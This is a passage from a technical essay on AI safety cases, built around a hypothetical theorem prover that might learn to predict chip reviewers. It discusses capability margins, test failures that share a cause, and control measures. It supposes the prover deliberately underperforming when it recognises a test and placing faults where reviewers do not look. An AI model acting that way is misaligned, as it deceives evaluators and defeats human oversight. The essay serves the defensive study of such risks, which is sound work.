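The weights of a finished prover do not improve when somebody publishes a better algorithm. They matter to the safety case only until the company trains a successor, which will benefit from both better algorithms and more computing power. Effective compute combines these two factors. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. A 100-fold margin means that a system would become dangerous only with 100 times the effective compute of the one tested.

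Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the algorithmic part grows. They took 1,324 scores of 179 language models on 38 standard tests and fitted a capability C to each model and a difficulty D to each test, so that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where α reflects how widely the questions on that test vary in difficulty. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training computation F:

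C = k ln F + q.

q stands for the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

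The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which generation of Llama k is taken from. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published figures on the company's training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that computation is no longer an adequate guide to what a model can do. A company that tracked only the size of its training runs would therefore miss much of the growth in capability.

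If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a margin of M lasts

ln M / ln g years.

At sixfold growth a year, a 100-fold margin lasts about 2.6 years. If we assume the company also increases its training computation fourfold a year, g is 24 and the margin lasts about 1.4 years. At that rate, even a 7,000-fold margin, equal to the slowdown from filtering medical text, would last less than three years.

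Progress may now be faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If progress at the 24-fold rate also doubled in speed, a 100-fold margin would last about nine months, with a range of about six to thirteen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the public cannot check much of the reasoning behind the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding also concerns a company at the frontier of general-purpose AI. A maker of theorem provers might progress more slowly, or it might adopt frontier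 methods and catch up in a single step.

To apply any of this to the prover, the company has to know how the prover's forecasts improve with effective compute. Suppose the company trains a series of smaller provers and finds that each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the bits removed.

| Strongest method so far | Margin in bits | Growth in effective compute that uses it up | Time at 24-fold a year |
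|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5-fold | 210-fold | 20 months |
| Examples, tools and long reasoning | 3.3-fold | 55-fold | 15 months |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 decisions | 1.7-fold | 5.5-fold | 6 months |

Sampling error reduces the last figure further. If the company uses the upper bound of 0.040 bits from 2,000 test decisions, the margin covers only a twofold increase in effective compute, which takes less than three months at this rate.

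### What effective compute leaves out

The calculation treats capability as one quantity that rises smoothly, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Their scale predicts most test scores well, but Claude models do better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images. A prover could likewise match the forecast on proofs but exceed it at predicting reviewers.

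Effective compute also describes training, but a system derives knowledge while it runs. The company can let the same prover reason for a thousand times as many steps, or give it a better statistics program, without changing its effective compute.

As capability grows, the ability to reach a conclusion is especially likely to appear suddenly if the conclusion requires many steps. For example, the prover might have to get all ten steps of its reasoning right to work out what a hurried reviewer will skip.

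| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

At 50%, the testers would more likely than not see no success in 458 runs and so have no early results to extrapolate from. Yet a moderate improvement in general reasoning might be enough for the prover to succeed in a third of runs. A smooth curve fitted to small provers is therefore less reliable for knowledge that the prover has to derive than for stored knowledge that a larger network recalls more accurately.

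Pretraining loss, which some researchers favour as a measure of progress, has a related weakness in that it does not account for reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.51. Using their average value of k, this difference of 0.74 equals about 80 times as much training computation. Using the values from individual generations of Llama, it equals anywhere from 40 to almost 500 times as much. Two models with about the same pretraining loss can therefore differ in capability by nearly as much as a 100-fold margin in training computation.

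Tests on small provers may also give the wrong rate of growth. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help large models much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a new design improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that tested this design only on small provers would think it had used almost none of its margin. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for such differences and assumed that algorithms help equally at every scale.

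Watching for a change in the trend gives some protection, but detection is slow. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress two to three months after it began, and raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no change. If the rate doubled, a margin expected to last six months would last only three, so a company could lose most of it before it had a reliable warning.

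### Buffers in laboratory policies

A company that tests at intervals needs a buffer at least as large as the growth it expects before it can act on the next result. If that takes T years and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the buffer must be at least g^T. At 24-fold a year, this is 2.2-fold for three months and 4.9-fold for six. At twice that exponential rate (576-fold a year), it is 4.9-fold for three months and 24-fold for six. The prover's 5.5-fold allowance is enough in three of these four cases, though only narrowly in the two that require 4.9-fold, and only if the company ignores sampling error.

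Google DeepMind's approach is close to this reasoning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since replaced by later versions, set an alert threshold for each dangerous capability, meant to warn when a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress sped up and the "safety buffer" became too small, the company could test more often or move the threshold. The framework tied the buffer to the rate of progress, but the rule as stated gave no number. Google DeepMind still applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added another set of tracked levels in some domains.

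Anthropic has moved from fixed triggers towards regular reports. In the first version of its policy, the company defined capability levels in advance and promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. At a growth rate of 24-fold a year, effective compute quadruples in about five months, so the two triggers would now come at almost the same time.

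Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes reports every three to six months on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. The same article says that two years under the earlier versions had shown how hard it was to be sure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A calendar schedule does not depend on anyone's estimate of effective compute, but if the pace of progress doubles, so does the amount of progress between two reports.

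Google DeepMind's precedent is more useful for the chip company because it makes the interval between tests depend on the margin. With a 5.5-fold margin, a six-month interval might be short enough at the 24-fold rate, but only if the testers could finish the next round and the company could withdraw the prover on the last day of the six months. Allowing even one month for that work would raise the required margin to 6.4-fold.

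### Near the tested system and far beyond it

The AI Security Institute considers its template a good argument, though only an indicative one, when a system's capabilities are low enough. Its researchers expect three doubts to matter more as a system nears the threshold: whether the tests represent the real danger, whether a system below the threshold might be unsafe anyway, and whether the system is underperforming on purpose. A system far below the threshold can be somewhat better than its score without becoming dangerous. If the prover's best score after fine-tuning had been 0.001 bits, the company would still have had a 5-fold margin even if the testers had missed nine-tenths of the prover's ability.

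Others doubt that any finite margin is enough for a system that reasons far better than the one tested. Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about much else, but both treated an AI's ignorance of people as holding only over a limited range of capability. A margin measures only how much information one system extracted from its data, while the data processing inequality sets the same ceiling for every system. If the chip designs and other inputs determine what the engineers will accept, a sufficiently strong reasoner could remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, 14 times the company's limit. This is true whether a weaker prover scores 0.03 or 0.001.

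A margin could hold however capable the prover becomes if the designs contain very little information about the engineers. If even a perfect reasoner could extract no more than 0.04 bits per decision from them, added capability would never take the prover past the limit. This may be true, but the prover's score cannot establish it. The company would have to show it from the origin of the data, and the prover's head start over the control is already evidence against it.

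The two positions apply to different decisions. A wide margin, corrected for sampling error and tested with strong elicitation, can justify using the present prover and perhaps a successor with a few times its effective compute. For a successor with a thousand times the compute, the company should assume it will extract all the information in the data, and should therefore determine what that information is.

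## Combining the evidence and deciding when it expires

The company has an account of where the prover's training data came from, and results from three kinds of test: probes, behavioural tests and fine-tuning. The training data puts an upper limit on what the prover could know about the engineers, but the company cannot measure that limit. The tests complement this by providing measurements, though these are only lower bounds.

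When several tests find nothing, multiplying their error rates is correct only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, the small number it produces can be falsely reassuring.

### Tests that fail together

Suppose the prover does contain a human model good enough to break the company's limit, and each of the three tests misses it with probability 0.2. (All figures about the prover are again invented.) If the tests fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008. Now suppose there is one chance in ten that the tests share a flaw that blinds all of them, and that they otherwise fail independently:

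P(all three miss) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.107.

The shared flaw makes it 13 times as likely that all three tests fail. It also raises each test's miss rate to 28%, but that explains little of the increase, since three independent tests with that miss rate would all fail only 2% of the time. Adding more tests with the same flaw cannot bring the probability that they all fail below 10%.

If the company started with even odds that the prover had a human model, and the tests never raised false alarms, three clean results would reduce the probability to 0.8% if the tests were independent, but only to 9.7% given the possible common flaw.

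Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, they all fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if their failures are perfectly correlated. In an analysis they call exploratory, they compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged that the methods easiest to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails for different reasons.

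The same is true of the company's tests. If it replaces one of them with a crude test that misses the human model half the time but does not share the flaw, the probability that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.068. This is lower than before, even though the new test is much worse.

The tests may all share a flaw if the testers look only for human-like representations of humans. They might probe for a direction that means "reviewer" or "attention", and ask the prover questions that make sense only to a system with such concepts. They might also build positive controls around a habit that a person could easily describe, such as skipping one corner of the chip. If the prover predicts acceptance from a combination of hundreds of timing measurements that matches no human concept, every test could miss it. The positive controls would make this worse, because detecting the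 planted habit would increase the testers' trust in the tests.

| Common flaw | Why all three tests could miss the knowledge | A check that does not share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers look only for human-like concepts | The prover represents acceptance as a property of circuits | Fine-tune on the raw decisions, with no categories chosen by the testers |
| The record of decisions is out of date | The labels describe engineers who have since left | Ask the present engineers to review a sample again |
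| The test designs are too ordinary | The engineers' habits matter only in unusual designs | Let outsiders choose the designs |
| The tests are too short | The prover needs long reasoning to work out what reviewers skip | Allow more reasoning time than the prover will have in use |
| The prover underperforms whenever it recognises a test | Its answers and perhaps its activations differ from those in normal work | Add random noise to the weights and see whether its score rises |

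The last check, from research that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, is to add noise. Noise should gradually lower an ignorant system's score, but it may at first raise the score of a system that is holding back, by disrupting whatever makes it hold back.

### Assurance 2.0 and the trouble with a single number

Every claim that supports the company's top claim must be true for the argument to work, whereas one successful test is enough to find a human model. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method deals with arguments of this kind. Its users first build a positive case, in which each step follows logically from the ones below it. They then search for defeaters and decide whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

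Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to the cyber inability argument of Goemans and colleagues. They worked through a small part, the claim that the developer would detect a novel kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This part has seven elements: three steps supported by evidence, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and a statement that connects the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave the elements illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives a confidence of only 17%.

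Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the calculation can't guarantee any confidence. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements, and the full argument has many more. The prover's top claim depends on five other claims. If those are independent, 95% confidence in each would give only 77% confidence in the top claim.

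Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify any of the numbers that go into such a calculation. Many are subjective judgements about future events, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system, and data on these may not exist. Multiplication also assumes that the elements are independent, although several of them may depend on the same team and budget. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but that lower bound holds however the doubts are related. A more thorough argument can also score worse, because every additional claim adds some doubt. In a survey they cite, only one of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of quantitative methods.

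They tried to make the judgements more reproducible by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, act as a panel of experts in different fields. Each copy estimated a probability, was given a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. It then estimated that seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber argument were each 62% to 73% likely to hold, and repeated runs gave similar answers. But copies of one model could easily share a mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

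Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues conclude that these numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for deciding whether a system is safe. They suggest that developers and regulators could more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has reduced them. They recommend that critics inside and outside the company search for defeaters, since the people who build a safety case want it to succeed. They also recommend giving the executives who make the final decision a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence and reasoning, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence.

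Their account also includes a formula for judging whether a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds much to the first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

Suppose a clean test result has raised the company's confidence in the prover's ignorance from 50% to 83%. A clean result from an independent test that also misses 20% of human models would raise it to 96%. A near-copy of the first test would almost certainly come out clean again whether or not the prover was ignorant, so it would leave the confidence at about 83%.

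### A reviewer's questions

Barrett and colleagues advise addressing doubts about the reasoning first, then doubts that could require large changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest by how likely each doubt is to be justified, how much confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, and how much work that would take. A reviewer of the company's argument could likewise start with its logic, because good test results do not establish safety if the claim they support does not imply it.

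| Question | Answer that should sink the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly can the prover not predict, about which engineers and until when? | "It does not understand people", or any other claim that no test could contradict |
| 2. Could a faulty design pass without good forecasts of the engineers? | Yes, for instance through repeated resubmission, and no other safeguard prevents it |
| 3. What information will reach the prover while it is in use? | Decisions, messages or files that the tests did not allow for |
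| 4. Did the tests detect the knowledge in a positive control? | No, or nobody tried |
| 5. How hard did the testers try to draw out the prover's knowledge? | They did no fine-tuning, or gave the prover less time or fewer tools than it will have in use |
| 6. Is the upper bound on its best score below the limit for every kind of design in which a missed fault would be serious? | No, or the company knows only the average |
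| 7. Will the margin last until the company can act on the next test? | No, or nobody has estimated how fast it will shrink |
| 8. What single mistake could make every test come out clean? | A plausible one that nobody has checked for |
| 9. How many earlier versions failed these tests? | Most of them, and nobody can explain why this one is different |
| 10. Who has tried to prove the argument wrong? | Only the people who built it |
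| 11. What would make the company withdraw the prover, and who can order it? | Nothing specific, or only somebody whose bonus depends on keeping it in use |

The company's argument could fail at question 6. Its upper bound of 0.040 bits comes from all 2,000 test decisions together. If these are spread evenly over four kinds of circuit, each kind has 500 decisions, and the same score would give each kind an upper bound of 0.051 bits, just above the limit.

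Question 9 matters because a clean result is less reassuring if most versions of the prover acquire a human model. Suppose nine in ten versions have one, and the three tests together miss it with probability 0.107. If the company keeps training new versions until one passes, that version has a 49% chance of containing a human model, compared with 9.7% if only half of the versions had one. The company should therefore report every failed version and reserve at least one test that it never uses to choose among versions.

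### Events that void the argument

Even an argument that holds up under all these questions applies only to the prover as the company tested it, under the assumed conditions. Later changes can give the prover new information about people or help it make better use of what it already has.

| Event | Effect on the argument from the data | What the company must do about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Void until somebody has traced where the data came from | Repeat them all, because the weights have changed |
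| Human feedback | Void, because each reported decision carries information about the engineers | Repeat them after fine-tuning on as many decisions as the prover will receive |
| Contact with users | Void, because the prover can learn from what users write and how they react | Repeat them with the new users' decisions |
| New tools | Void if a tool brings in outside information, as a web browser does | Repeat them with the tools |
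| More reasoning time | None | Repeat them with at least as much time |
| A better elicitation method | None | Repeat them with the new method |

The last event is unusual because nothing about the prover has changed. An unrelated research group could make the company's test results obsolete just by publishing a new method.

The European Union has a similar list for general-purpose AI models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. Examples include further training, additional tools, more computation while the model runs, changes in use, serious incidents and much better methods of evaluation. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment. It must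 also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Companies may choose other ways to comply with EU law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A theorem prover is probably too specialised for these rules to cover, but the company could adopt the list anyway.

In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt about a claim makes it and every claim that depends on it unsupported, but doesn't show that they are false. When somebody publishes a better elicitation method, the company's claim becomes unsupported until the testers have tried that method. If they then find that the prover removes 0.06 bits, the claim is false.

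A developer can avoid redoing the safety case after every change by allowing for some changes from the beginning. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a specified amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new safety case once this allowance runs out.

Lee and colleagues propose a living safety case, which the developer revises with each version. It links each claim to indicators that the developer monitors, with acceptable ranges set in advance. It also includes a comparison showing no statistically significant loss of safety since the previous version. Relying on that comparison alone is risky because small losses can add up. If each new prover removes 20% more bits than the last, the scores might go from 0.030 to 0.036, 0.043 and 0.052. With 2,000 test decisions per version, the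 company could easily find no significant difference at any step, even though the last step crosses the limit. It should also compare every version with the fixed limit.

A useful indicator for the prover would work even if the engineers noticed nothing wrong. The company could place faults at random in some designs before review and record how many the engineers miss. A second team, or a later failure of the chip, would reveal some of the prover's own faults that the engineers had missed. If the engineers miss 10% of the random faults but 30% of the prover's, the company should suspend the safety case and investigate. The prover's faults may just be harder to see, but they may also be in places where the prover has learned that nobody looks.

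### What the developer can still claim

If the argument fails because the company changed the prover, the company can often undo the change. The argument about the old weights, without the new tool or the extra reasoning time, still has whatever support it had before. Undoing changes does not help if the argument failed because of a better elicitation method, since the old results are then in doubt too.

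The company might instead argue that the prover plans too poorly to exploit what it knows. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this kind of indirect argument weaker than direct tests of manipulation, because it depends on a complete list of the abilities an attack requires. An argument that the prover has no wish to hide faults would be weaker still, since they judge current methods for showing this largely insufficient.

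That leaves control, for which they recommend detecting attempts at manipulation, disrupting the flow of information from the system to its users, and strengthening the people and procedures that the system might exploit. The comparison with random faults is one way to detect manipulation. An ordinary program could disrupt the flow of information by redrawing every circuit in a standard layout before the engineers see it, so that the prover cannot make a design look familiar.

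The company can strengthen its procedures by making the engineers less predictable. If they always skip the same one of a chip's 64 blocks, a prover that knows which one can get a fault past them every time. If a random draw picks the skipped block after the prover has submitted the design, the fault escapes inspection only about once in 64 designs, and knowing the engineers' old habits no longer helps the prover choose a block. The company could introduce this rule while it still believes that the prover is ignorant, so that it already has some protection if the inability argument fails.
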